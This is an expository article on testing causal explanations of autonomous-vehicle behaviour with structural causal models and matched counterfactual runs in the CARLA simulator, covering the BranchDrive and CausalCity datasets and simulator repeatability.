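# Testing causal explanations of autonomous driving against simulated counterfactual outcomes

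## Causal models and the unobserved outcome of a drive

When an autonomous vehicle does something unexpected, engineers, regulators and passengers want to know why. Suppose a car brakes hard on a quiet street. "Because a pedestrian stepped off the kerb" is a causal explanation because it names something that made a difference to what the car did. It implies that if the pedestrian had stayed on the kerb and everything else had been the same, the car would have carried on. That drive never took place, so no sensor recorded its outcome. Anyone who wants to check the explanation has to get the outcome from a model of how cars and drivers behave, or from a driving simulator that can run the scene again with one thing changed.

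How a crash is judged can depend on an outcome that nobody observed. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near an elementary school. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a model of a hypothetical driver. Waymo did not name the model, but it may have used the framework introduced in its *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) for modelling how quickly drivers respond when a crash is imminent.

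Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reported the comparison but cautioned that it was "not that simple". One difficulty is that a human driver is only one of the alternatives worth asking about. The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. One question is whether the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 15 mph. Another is whether an attentive human would have been driving at 17 mph past the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), noted nearby. These questions concern different hypothetical drives, so their answers may differ. The NTSB had not determined a probable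 cause when it released its account on 3 March 2026.

### Structural causal models

Reasoning about a drive that did not happen requires a description of what depends on what, and of what would stay the same if one thing changed. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, review three frameworks for this: potential outcomes, causal graphs and structural equations. In all three, causal conclusions require assumptions beyond the associations in the data. Much of the work on driving uses the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1990s.

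*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a structural causal model. The model contains modelled variables and exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. Each modelled variable has a structural equation, a function that gives its value from its direct causes and from exogenous variables. The model also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which represents the variation between cases that the model does not explain.

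A structural equation is written like ordinary algebra but works in one direction only. For example, a speedometer reading equals the car's speed plus instrument error. Algebra allows the rearrangement "speed equals reading minus error", but moving the needle does not change the car's speed. Pearl (2009), in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, therefore treats each equation as a mechanism that assigns a value to the variable on its left and keeps working when someone changes the other mechanisms.

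This independence gives the word "intervention" an exact meaning. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Pearl writes this operation as do(x). The variable's usual causes no longer affect it, so any change that follows must come from the variable itself.

Exogenous variables, as Pearl insists, are part of physical reality even when nobody can measure them. They are easy to mistake for the error terms of a statistical regression, which are by-products of fitting a line to data. A driver's reaction delay is an example of an exogenous variable, and a small model of two cars shows its effect.

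### Two cars and a reaction delay

Two cars travel in one lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The leader brakes. The follower reacts after a delay and then brakes exactly as hard. Once braking, both cars need the same distance to stop, so the follower uses up 20 metres of the initial gap for every second of delay:

final gap = initial gap − 20 × reaction delay

The leader is never faster than the follower, so the gap cannot grow before both cars stop. A crash happens exactly when the formula gives a negative number.

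The reaction delay is exogenous, and the final gap is a modelled variable whose structural equation is the braking formula. The initial gap has its own equation, in which it depends on the driver's habits and the traffic. An intervention that sets the initial gap to 20 m removes that equation and leaves the braking formula unchanged. Because drivers differ, we assume their delays are uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds.

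Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about such a system into three levels by the information needed to answer them. Association questions are about what we can infer about y from observing x, written P(y | x). Intervention questions are about what happens to y if we set x, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a case whose actual course we already know, and Pearl puts "Why?" at this level. The three levels apply to the two cars as follows.

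| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Of the drivers observed following at 20 m, what share crash? | It depends on who follows that closely |
| Intervention | If every driver had to follow at 20 m, what share would crash? | One half |
| Counterfactual | One driver followed at 30 m and stopped with 4 m to spare. Would that driver have crashed from 20 m? | Yes |

The associational answer is unstable because it depends on which drivers choose which gaps. If only people who react within a second follow at 20 m, the records contain no crashes at that distance, and close following looks harmless. Setting the gap for everyone removes this dependence. At 20 m, the half of drivers with delays above one second crash. At 30 m nobody does, since even a delay of 1.5 seconds uses no more than the 30 m available. The average effect of shortening the gap from 30 m to 20 m is therefore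 to raise the crash rate from zero to one half.

An invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows that the levels can differ even more than this. Doctors give a drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease ever show. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug lowers survival on average, although it appears to help because resistant people are more likely to take it. Of the patients who don't take the drug and die, about 2% would have survived if they had taken it.

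Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Collecting more data from ordinary driving does not solve this, because all of it is at the level of association. Controlled experiments reach the next level, intervention, but not the level of counterfactuals. Pearl explains that this is because a patient who died after treatment cannot be tested again without it. If equal shares of a treated and an untreated group die, the treatment may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have saved some people and killed as many others.

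### Abduction, action, prediction

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out the three-step algorithm for answering a counterfactual question. The first step, abduction, uses evidence from the episode to update our beliefs about the exogenous variables. The second, action, replaces the equation of the variable we want to change. The third, prediction, runs the altered model with the updated beliefs.

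The driver began 30 m behind the car in front and stopped with 4 m to spare. In the abduction step, solving 30 − 20 × delay = 4 gives a delay of 1.3 seconds. The action step changes the initial gap to 20 m. In the prediction step, the same delay gives 20 − 20 × 1.3 = −6, so the driver would have needed 6 m more road to stop and would have hit the car in front.

Pearl gives a shortcut for linear equations like this one, which is to start with the actual outcome and add the effect per unit times the size of the change. Here that gives 4 + 1 × (20 − 30) = −6, as before. The average and individual effects are the same in metres, since every driver ends up with 10 m less, but they can differ in crashes. A driver with a delay of 0.8 seconds would still have stopped with 4 m to spare from the shorter distance. The crash rate of one half is correct for the population, but in this model it is not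 the probability of a crash for any particular driver whose delay we know.

Skipping abduction turns the question back into one about an intervention. The delay can then be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the chance of a crash from 20 m is again one half. Some evidence narrows the delay only partly. If a witness can say only that the final gap was between 2 and 12 m, the delay was between 0.9 and 1.4 seconds, and the chance of a crash from 20 m is 80%. If we know only that the driver did not crash from 30 m, we learn nothing about the delay, because no driver crashes from that distance.

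Evidence from after the moment of the change can also be useful. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching an intersection where, a little later, a red car comes out of a side street. The task is to predict what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The video up to the moment of the change shows no sign of the red car, so a prediction from that video alone may be plausible and still leave the red car out, even though it would have emerged in either case.

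All of this assumes that the exogenous variables have the same values in the real drive and the imagined one. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) identifies this as the assumption behind the standard method. Here it means that the driver's delay is 1.3 seconds at either distance, which may not hold, because someone following at 20 m may watch the brake lights more closely. If the delay dropped to 0.9 seconds, the car would stop with 2 m to spare and the verdict would reverse. Making the delay a modelled variable that depends on the gap would fix this. Pearl points out that the assumptions of a causal diagram lie in the arrows it leaves out, and in this case adding an arrow from gap to delay can change whether the model predicts a crash.

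### What needs explaining

"Why did the car do that?" can be a question about three different things, and the comparison that answers it changes with each.

A causal explanation may concern the planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the next path and speed. The planner is a program, so one can run it again on the same input with a single object removed. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) does this with a neural-network planner called PlanT 2.0 and measures how far the planned speed and path change. Both measurements are necessary because an object may affect mainly one of them. On a road with one lane in each direction, a slow vehicle ahead may reduce the planned speed without changing the path, whereas on a wider road the planner may change lane at nearly constant speed.

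Another question is whether one road user influenced another. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, give the example of a red car whose overtaking makes a green car slow down. Their method plans for the green car twice, once in the world as observed and once in a simulated world where the red car keeps to its previous action. If the two plans differ enough, the overtaking counts as a cause. Because a human driver's planner is not available to run, Howard and colleagues assume that drivers act to maximise some reward, and they estimate from the driver's actual choice how much weight that driver gave to safe distance, speed and staying in lane. These motives play the same role as the reaction delay in the example of the two cars, but they are much harder to recover.

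The third subject is a crash from Howard and Kunze's (2024) *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, in which a red vehicle overtakes while a green one accelerates towards it from the opposite direction, and they collide. Both actions were necessary, since removing either one would prevent the collision. This is the "but-for" test from law, and Howard and Kunze link their measure of causation to its wording in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. They do not try to divide the blame, which depends on the order of events and local law.

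The but-for test is known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two vehicles each block the lane completely, removing either one leaves the car braking just as hard, so the test finds that neither caused it to brake. More elaborate definitions of causation, such as Joseph Halpern's, handle such cases by also varying the surrounding circumstances. Howard and Kunze use the simple form, so their method can miss these causes, as can any method that removes one object at a time.

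In Santa Monica, the planner braked because the girl was in front of the car. The collision is harder to explain, because her dash into the road, the vehicle that hid her and the car's speed may all pass the but-for test. The two explanations also require different measurements. To explain the braking, it can be enough to compare the planner's output with and without the girl at a single instant, which gives a plan change. Explaining the collision requires driving the altered scene onward to get a re-driven outcome, because a collision develops over time.

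### CARLA and three uses of a simulator

CARLA, the simulator that appears most often in this research, was presented in 2017 by Alexey Dosovitskiy and four colleagues as an open simulator for urban driving. It provides virtual towns with vehicles and pedestrians, computes how the vehicles move, and renders what a camera on the ego vehicle (the vehicle being controlled or explained) would record. Researchers connect their own driving software to the ego vehicle and script the rest of the scene. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez chose CARLA because they could remove one object and keep everything else in the scene unchanged. Zhang and colleagues contrast simulation with real roads, where each episode happens under only one action and no one records what would have happened under another.

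A simulator fits the theory unusually well. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that when scientists know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, they can answer any causal question by simulating them. In CARLA, the code supplies the mechanisms, and the researcher sets most of the exogenous variables, including a simulated driver's reaction delay. Abduction then takes little work, provided that the simulator can reliably repeat a scene. Matched runs have the same setup and history and differ only in the chosen intervention, so the difference between their results is the effect of that intervention in that episode.

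Researchers use such runs as training data for causal models. They can have a simulator assign following distances at random, so that the distances no longer depend on drivers' habits, and then fit the structural equations to the results. In 2024, Maier and colleagues used this method to build a model of two vehicles in convoy for testing driver-assistance systems. Howard and colleagues object that the model covers only that scenario and depends on CARLA for its equations. Once such a model is fitted, though, researchers can use it to answer further questions without running the simulator again each time.

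Other methods run new simulations while they search for an explanation. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) starts from a failure and allows a fixed number of runs, between 100 and 400. The method uses a third of the runs to find conditions that were necessary for the failure, then uses those conditions to direct the search for a changed scenario in which the system does not fail. Each run takes time, so much of the method is about choosing which alternatives to try.

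Researchers can also use a simulator to score explanations produced by other methods. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested whether a planner's attention weights, numbers inside the network that many people read as a guide to what it is responding to, identify the objects that affect its driving. They removed the objects one at a time in more than 80,000 CARLA scenes and used the resulting changes in the plan as the reference. They then computed precision, the share of named causes that are true causes, and recall, the share of true causes that are named. Zhang and colleagues similarly use re-driven CARLA scenes to grade predicted videos of alternative drives.

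Results used this way are called simulated ground truth, but how closely they match the truth depends on the question. A simulator can run the same planner program that needs explaining, but it can only use a model of a human driver. If the programmer gave that model a reaction delay of 1.3 seconds at every distance, the run will end in a crash whether or not a real driver would have been more alert at 20 m.

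## Running the same scene twice in CARLA

Matched runs show the effect of an intervention only if nothing else differs between them. This is hard to arrange because a driving simulator consists of several programs that exchange messages while they compute physics, render images and move the other road users, and small differences in timing can change where the cars end up.

### What CARLA controls and records

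The current release, CARLA 1.0, runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 5.8. On 17 November 2026, TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced that it had contributed to CARLA 1.0's built-in Autoware support. According to CARLA's documentation, users can control the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and weather from their own programs. They can also mount cameras, lidars and radars on a vehicle and collect the sensor data along with the simulator's ground truth. For causal work, the most useful record is often a simple log of the steering, throttle and brake commands at every step, which shows whether the planned intervention happened and whether it began and ended on time.

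CARLA is probably popular as much because it is accessible as because it is realistic. It is free and open source, and a public leaderboard opened in September 2020 where anyone could test driving software and share the results (CARLA, 2020). Other groups have since built benchmarks on CARLA, so a researcher who wants to explain a planner's behaviour can often find a planner that already runs in the simulator.

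### Settings for a repeatable run

By default, each step of simulated time in CARLA lasts as long as the computer took to compute it, and the simulator does not wait for the driving software to respond. Both defaults make it harder to produce matched runs. If the computer is busy when the brake command is due, the command may arrive a step late. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s would then cover an extra metre before it starts to brake.

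To run the same scene twice, researchers fix the time step and switch on synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for a signal from the user's program before each step. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, part of the documentation for the 0.9 versions, lists three more conditions. Synchronous mode must be on before the world loads, because traffic lights and other objects may otherwise start at slightly different times. The user must also reload the world before every repetition, and should send commands in batches because an overloaded simulator can lose individual commands.

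Background traffic needs its own setting because CARLA's Traffic Manager, the module that drives the other vehicles, makes some choices at random. Starting its random-number generator from the same number, called a seed, makes it repeat the same sequence of choices. CARLA (2020) introduced the seed option in version 0.9.11, and it works only in synchronous mode. According to the documentation, all these settings together give "the same outcome for every simulation run".

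### Measuring the noise floor

Anyone can check that promise by running an unaltered scene many times. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022), in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, did so at a simulated T-junction. They set up six tests with different mixtures of cars and pedestrians, half of which included a collision, and gave every road user a fixed route. They ran each test 1,000 times in synchronous mode with a time step of 0.05 seconds, and also varied how busy the computer was with other work. They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position at each moment across the repeats, and reported the largest value.

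When only pedestrians were present, the runs differed by less than a trillionth of a metre. With vehicles in the scene, the largest deviation was 59 cm. Deviations grew after collisions and when other work used more than about 75% of the computer's capacity. Once Chance and colleagues excluded both conditions, the largest deviation fell to 0.98 cm, just within their 1 cm tolerance. In one test, a car hit a pedestrian, and about five seconds later a second car not involved in the collision also began to vary from run to run. So in that version of CARLA, a researcher could reproduce the events leading up to a crash fairly well, but not what happened afterwards.

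Large deviations can also be rare. In preliminary tests, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and the other three were off by roughly 10 cm or more. At that rate, about three in four batches of 100 repeats would contain no such run. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the largest deviation instead of the average, and increasing the number of repeats tenfold at a time until testers are confident the largest deviation will stay within the tolerance.

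The spread between unaltered runs is the noise floor for that scene on that computer. Suppose removing a parked van moves the ego vehicle's stopping point by 30 cm. If the stopping point varies by less than 1 cm between runs with the van in place, the van made a difference. If it varies by 59 cm, one pair of runs shows very little. The researcher could compare averages over hundreds of runs of each version, but that would give the average effect of removing the van, not its effect in a particular episode.

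These measurements are old. Chance and colleagues used version 0.9.6, and in August 2021 corkyw10 announced in *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* that collisions had become fully deterministic under certain conditions. The later move to Unreal Engine 5 replaced the PhysX physics engine with Chaos, according to CARLA's *Release 0.10.0*. The 59 cm figure may therefore be wrong for CARLA 1.0, and the promise in the 0.9 documentation may not hold for it either. A researcher who needs a noise floor for the new version should measure it again.

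### Thirteen versions of one drive

*BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) introduced what may be the largest published set of matched runs for this purpose. For each scene, the set contains one drive by an expert and twelve in which something else happens at a chosen moment. The expert is a program that can use simulator information a real car's sensors would not provide.

Collection takes two passes. In the first, the expert drives the whole route. A detector then searches the finished drive for a manoeuvre that mattered for safety, such as braking for an obstacle, and places the branching moment just before it. The detector may use the expert's later actions, but not the result of any intervention. In the second pass, the simulator reruns the route from the start for each of the twelve interventions, with the same map, scenario, traffic seed and time step. The expert drives up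 to the branching moment, the intervention replaces its commands for 50 steps (2.5 seconds), and then the expert takes over again.

There are four types of intervention, each at three strengths. Throttle and brake run from 0 to 1, and steering from −1 to 1.

| Intervention | Steering | Throttle | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate straight | 0 | At least 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 | 0 |
| Brake | Expert's current choice | 0 | At least 0.3, 0.5 or 1 |
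| Steer left | −0.05, −0.10 or −0.15 | Copied from the first drive | Copied from the first drive |
| Steer right | 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 | Copied from the first drive | Copied from the first drive |

Whether a control is "current choice" or "copied" affects what a run means. In a braking run, the expert can still steer around an obstacle, so the steering equation in the structural causal model stays in place. In a steering run, recorded values also replace the throttle and brake equations. If steering left takes the car towards a parked lorry, the car still uses the throttle and brake values recorded in the original lane. The run shows what would have happened if the car had steered left with the same pedal movements, which may be quite different from what would have happened if the expert had decided to go left.

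Accelerating straight changes both the car's speed and its steering, so if the car hits something, it is unclear from the run which change caused the collision. Khanzada and colleagues therefore describe the interventions as complete manoeuvres, not as tests of one control at a time.

Because the expert takes over again after the intervention, the later part of each run shows the result of braking for 2.5 seconds and then driving well. A less skilful driver might not have recovered. Khanzada and colleagues limit their main measurements to those 2.5 seconds: the ego vehicle's path, its closest distance to other road users, the shortest projected time to a collision, how far forward it went, and how sharply it accelerated, jerked and turned. This keeps the expert's recovery out of the results, but it undervalues manoeuvres whose benefits come later.

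### Replaying the route or restoring a saved state

Replaying each route from the beginning is slow and lets small differences build up before the branching moment. The alternative is to save the simulator's complete state at that moment and start all thirteen futures from the copy. This would come very close to ideal abduction, since every hidden factor would start with the same value in every future.

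According to CARLA's *Core concepts*, its recorder saves snapshots of a simulation so that users can re-enact it precisely. Continuing a drive differently is harder than playing it back, because the simulator also needs whatever determines each road user's next move. Khanzada and colleagues list the internal states of the Traffic Manager, the programs controlling the other road users, the queues of sensor data and the random-number generators. BranchDrive restores none of these from a saved copy, so the replay has to recreate them by repeating the same steps.

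That is why they call each result a "matched intervention rollout" and do not claim to have measured exact causal effects. They can check whether two drives looked alike before the branching moment, but they cannot check every hidden variable. Drives that look alike may still differ in the phase of a traffic light further down the road or in the state of another car's controller.

### How closely the runs matched

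Khanzada and colleagues measured how closely each of the twelve runs matched the expert's original drive up to the branching moment. They compared timing, the ego vehicle's position, heading, speed and controls, and data on other road users where available. For each variable, they took the largest discrepancy within each of 442 training scenes and set the limit at the 99th percentile of those values. They then applied the limits to 95 held-out test scenes.

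Of the 1,140 pairs of runs in the test scenes, 1,078 (94.6%) passed, which missed the 98% target set in advance. All twelve pairs passed in 87 of the 95 scenes (91.6%), which met a separate target of 90%.

The 62 failures therefore came from only eight scenes, an average of nearly eight per scene. Random mismatches would be spread across many more scenes. Some scenes may be especially hard to repeat, or the expert's original drive, with which all the others were compared, may have been the outlier.

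A pass is weaker evidence than it appears. The limits come from the training runs, so nearly all of those runs were bound to pass, however large their discrepancies. The test shows only that new scenes repeat about as well as the training scenes did. The limits, in metres and metres per second, give the size of the discrepancies allowed, and whether these are small enough depends on the size of the effect under study. The failures show that a fixed seed and synchronous mode were not enough to make these runs identical, though the cause could be CARLA, the expert or the collection software.

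A second check was for action leakage, where something in the drive before the branching moment reveals which intervention is coming. If all the braking runs took place on a busier computer, for instance, the effect of braking would be mixed up with the effect of the computer. Khanzada and colleagues trained five classifiers to guess the intervention from the earlier part of the drive. With thirteen possible interventions, chance accuracy is 7.692%. Four of the classifiers scored exactly that on the test scenes. The fifth scored 7.958%, or 90 correct guesses out of 1,131 instead of 87, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers deliberately added a clue, accuracy rose to at least 96.2%, so the classifiers could detect leakage of that kind.

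The leakage check would not reveal random differences between runs, because these carry no information about the intervention. Comparing the histories can catch random differences if they are large enough, but it could miss a small, consistent bias, which the leakage check may detect. Neither check can rule out a difference in something that nobody recorded.

### Which scenes survived

Khanzada and colleagues started with 24,116 attempted runs and ended with 7,878 drives in 606 groups of thirteen. The statistical sample size is 606 because the drives within a group share a scene.

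| Requirement | Groups remaining |
|---|---|
| Groups found in the raw collection | 2,467 |
| All thirteen runs present | 1,751 |
| Every control command as specified | 649 |
| All required recordings complete | 634 |
| Histories matched closely enough | 606 |

The requirement for exact controls removed 1,102 groups, far more than any other requirement. In some of the newer acceleration runs, for example, the expert kept steering when the steering should have been zero. Only 28 groups were removed for poorly matched histories, including two with inconsistent seeds. Most of the filtering therefore enforced the protocol, and the small number of groups left does not by itself show that CARLA repeats scenes badly.

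The filtering can still change which kinds of scenes remain. The collection began with 38 scenario types, and only nine are left. If the faulty acceleration runs were concentrated in certain types, those types may have disappeared for reasons unrelated to driving. One bad run also removes all thirteen in its group. Each group needs a full 2.5 seconds of data for every intervention, so if hard acceleration caused a crash that ended a run early, the filter would drop the whole scene, including some of the cases where the choice of action mattered most. Groups with poorly matched histories may come from the scenes where small differences grow fastest, such as those in dense traffic.

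The detector chooses the branching moment by looking for a recognisable response from the expert, so scenes where the expert failed to react, or reacted unusually, are probably underrepresented even before filtering. An average effect across the 606 groups therefore describes scenes that a competent driver handled in a familiar way and that the simulator could repeat.

BranchDrive has no noise floor for its outcomes, meaning a measure of how much they vary when the same scene is rerun unaltered. Khanzada and colleagues trained a model to predict the result of each of the thirteen actions and used the predictions to choose among them. Its choices left the ego vehicle on average 3.3 cm less space from other road users than the expert's drive did. Without repeated runs of the unaltered scene, they could not tell whether this difference was more than noise. The twelve replays show how much a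 scene varies up to the branching moment, because nothing has been changed until then, but not how much an unaltered scene varies over the next 2.5 seconds. One more expert drive per scene would have given a first estimate of that variation and required about 8% more runs.

### Scripted and reactive traffic

A researcher also has to decide whether other road users may respond to the change. Scripted vehicles follow the same path at the same speed whatever the ego vehicle does, while reactive vehicles adjust. CARLA's background traffic is reactive. According to CARLA's *Traffic Manager*, the module controlling this traffic looks up the positions and speeds of all vehicles and pedestrians at every step before it computes each vehicle's next command.

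Whether the other car is scripted or reactive can reverse the result even within 2.5 seconds. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 20 m behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s, and the intervention makes the ego vehicle brake at 8 m/s². A scripted follower keeps going at 20 m/s and hits it after about 2.2 seconds. A reactive follower with a delay of 0.8 seconds, like one of the drivers in the two-car example, brakes just as hard and stops 4 m behind it.

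Both runs are valid, but for different questions. The scripted run shows what the braking would have done if everyone else had moved exactly as before. That assumption is reasonable for the first fraction of a second, when nobody could have responded yet, and for objects that cannot respond at all. The reactive run includes other drivers' responses, which people usually mean to include when they ask what would have happened. Only the reactive run can show one driver influencing another, because scripted drivers ignore everyone else. However, its result depends on how the simulated drivers are programmed.

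Reactive traffic also makes runs harder to match. A car that is a few centimetres further back in one run may just miss a gap in traffic, and from then on the two drives have little in common. Reusing the seed does not always keep the exogenous variables the same. If all the simulated drivers draw from a single random sequence, and the intervention makes one of them draw an extra number, every driver after that one gets a different number from before. Giving each driver a separate sequence would reduce the problem.

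### CausalCity

Before BranchDrive, McDuff, Song and colleagues (2021) built *CausalCity*, a simulator designed for causal questions. It runs on AirSim, a simulator that uses Unreal Engine. A scenario file lists the vehicles, their starting points and instructions such as "turn left" or "merge right", and each car controls its own steering and braking. A researcher can rerun the file to get an identical run, or change one instruction and let the traffic adapt. This makes it easy to explore what would have happened if a driver had taken another route, whereas BranchDrive's interventions change the pedal and steering inputs.

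CausalCity also lets researchers plant misleading patterns. For example, they can make rain slow two cars at once, so that the cars' speeds rise and fall together although neither influences the other. McDuff and colleagues created a dataset in which some cars follow a leader and others merely drive nearby, and used it to test three existing methods for causal reasoning. The correct answers came from the scenario setup, which specifies who follows whom, so they did not need matched runs. But knowing who follows whom is not enough to predict how much a follower would slow down if the leader braked harder. That requires another run or a structural equation for the follower's speed.

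## Learning structural equations from simulator runs

Fitting a line to road data can give a badly wrong structural equation for following distance, because drivers choose their own following distances. The data would come from many drivers who had to brake, and the line would relate each driver's distance from the car in front before braking to the distance afterwards. Its slope is meant to be the number of metres of final gap that a driver gains from each extra metre of initial gap.

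### Confounding in road data

In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, suppose that slow reactors know they are slow. Each driver leaves 10 m plus 20 m for every second of reaction delay, so a driver with a delay of 0.5 seconds follows at 20 m and one with a delay of 1.5 seconds follows at 40 m. The extra distance exactly makes up for the extra delay, so they all stop 10 m behind the car in front. A regression of final gap on initial gap gives a slope of zero, as if following distance made no difference. The true slope is one, because any of these drivers would have stopped a metre closer if they had followed a metre closer.

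The slope can even have the wrong sign. If drivers leave 20 m plus only 10 m for each second of delay, the quickest follow at 25 m and stop with 15 m to spare, while the slowest follow at 35 m and stop with 5 m to spare. The slope is then −1, which makes a longer following distance look dangerous.

This is confounding, because the reaction delay affects both the distance a driver chooses and how the braking turns out. The usual remedy is to compare drivers who have the same delay, but road recordings rarely include the delay. Even if they did, the remedy would not work in either of these examples, because drivers with the same delay all follow at the same distance, and recording more drivers would not change that.

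In a simulator, the researcher can set the initial gap independently of the delay. If both vary at random, with initial gaps between 20 and 40 m, the estimated slope is close to one metre of final gap per metre of initial gap. With 100 runs, it usually falls between 0.8 and 1.2, because the delays, which the regression omits, shift the final gap as much as the changes in initial gap do. If the simulator logs each delay and the regression includes it, this scatter disappears, and three suitable runs are enough to recover the whole braking formula.

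### From a scenario to a fitted model

A real scenario has more variables, and nobody knows the right equations in advance. *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) works through an example at a junction in CARLA. SOTIF, or "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of the standard ISO 21448. It concerns hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, as when a working camera fails to detect a cyclist in poor light. The standard requires developers to identify and evaluate conditions that could trigger such hazards.

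Learning structural equations starts with choosing the variables. Neurohr looked at three possible causes of danger: objects that block the view, poor light and rain. The outcome was how hard the ego vehicle would need to brake to avoid a collision. Every run gives some information about required braking, which makes it more informative than a count of crashes when crashes are rare.

The next step is to construct the causal graph, which has an arrow wherever one variable may directly affect another. The graph determines which other variables to account for when estimating an effect. Experts often draw it by hand, and the arrows they leave out matter most, because each missing arrow rules out a direct effect.

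To generate data, Neurohr drew 900 combinations of settings uniformly from fixed ranges and ran them in CARLA. The ego vehicle's target speed ranged from 25 to 60 km/h and the cyclist's from 10 to 25 km/h. Starting positions, parked cars and weather also varied. The ego vehicle relied on a front camera and an object detector. The cyclist ignored the ego vehicle's right of way.

Neurohr then used the runs to estimate the model's conditional probabilities, which amount to a table for each variable showing how likely its values are for each combination of its direct causes' values. Tables require no assumption about the shape of a relationship, but they grow quickly as causes are added. A variable with four causes, each at three levels, needs 81 rows, so 900 runs would give an average of only about eleven cases per row.

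Tables also can't be used for abduction, since they may show that half of all drivers crash from 20 m without showing which half. Answering a counterfactual question about one driver requires an equation that includes the delay. Random interventions alone do not determine the form of that equation, but a researcher can test it in a simulator by rerunning the same driver from a different distance.

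Neurohr then used the fitted model to calculate average causal effects. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) defines this effect as the expected outcome with the condition set to present, minus the expected outcome with it set to absent. A blocked view raised the required braking by 2.01 m/s², or 82%. Low light raised it by 0.85 m/s², or 28%, compared with bright light. Heavy rain had almost no effect (−0.03 m/s²).

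Rain had no effect because, as Neurohr notes, CARLA did not implement it. The estimate is therefore correct for the simulator but is no evidence about wet roads. If rain changed nothing in these runs, the estimate of 0.03 m/s² roughly indicates the noise floor, and the effects of light and a blocked view are far above it.

Neurohr's list of eight steps goes straight from fitting the model to calculating effects. It would be safer to test the model first on interventions that were not used to fit it. Suppose that every run used to fit the braking formula took place at 20 m/s. The formula will predict further runs at that speed perfectly. At 30 m/s, it predicts that a driver with a one-second delay who follows at 25 m will stop with 5 m to spare, but in the simulator the driver needs 5 m more road than is available and crashes. A few runs at a new speed would expose this error, but testing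 on a random tenth of the original runs would not, because they all took place at 20 m/s.

### Choosing tests with a learned model

A fitted model can predict a test's outcome in far less time than a simulator run, which may take several minutes. Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, use this speed to search for dangerous scenarios. Their method, CART, learns a causal model from an initial set of tests or from past driving data. It uses the model to estimate how hypothetical tests would turn out, runs only the most promising ones in the simulator, and updates the model with the new results.

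Giamattei and colleagues illustrate the need for a causal model with an excerpt from their own data. The type of road affects both the vehicle's target speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. Invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose half of all drives are on bends and half on straight roads, and that the car leaves its lane in these shares of drives:

| Road | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
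| Bend | 30% | 40% |
| Straight | 5% | 15% |

Higher speed makes the car more likely to leave its lane on both bends and straight roads. But if the car goes fast on 20% of bends and 80% of straight roads, it leaves its lane in 20% of fast drives and 25% of slow ones. A tester who relied on these overall rates would look for failures at low speed.

To find the effect of setting the speed, one takes the result for each type of road and weights it by how common that road is overall:

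P(D | do(V = v)) = Σ P(D | V = v, R = r) × P(R = r), summed over road types r

Here V is speed, D is distance from the lane centre and R is road type. In the invented example, setting the speed to fast gives a risk of 27.5% and setting it to slow gives 17.5%, so driving fast raises the risk by ten percentage points. Giamattei and colleagues point out that if the road type was not recorded, the tester cannot answer this query without adding knowledge or assumptions.

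CART learns the causal graph as well as the numbers in its equations. Structure-discovery algorithms decide which arrows to draw by checking which variables remain statistically related once others are taken into account. They typically assume faithfulness, which means that causal effects do not cancel each other out. Data from the drivers who all stopped 10 m from the car in front violate this assumption. Their final gap is the same whatever their initial gap, so an algorithm given that data would leave out the arrow between the two. Giamattei and colleagues write that controlled experiments avoid this problem and are more accurate, but can be expensive or impossible to run.

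In tests on Pylot, a driving system connected to CARLA, CART exposed more safety violations than search algorithms that pursue several safety requirements at once, and did so more efficiently. This is good evidence that the model helps to choose tests, but weaker evidence that its equations are correct. CART runs each suggested test before counting a violation, so a wrong prediction only wastes a few minutes of computing. An explanation taken directly from the model would not be checked this way.

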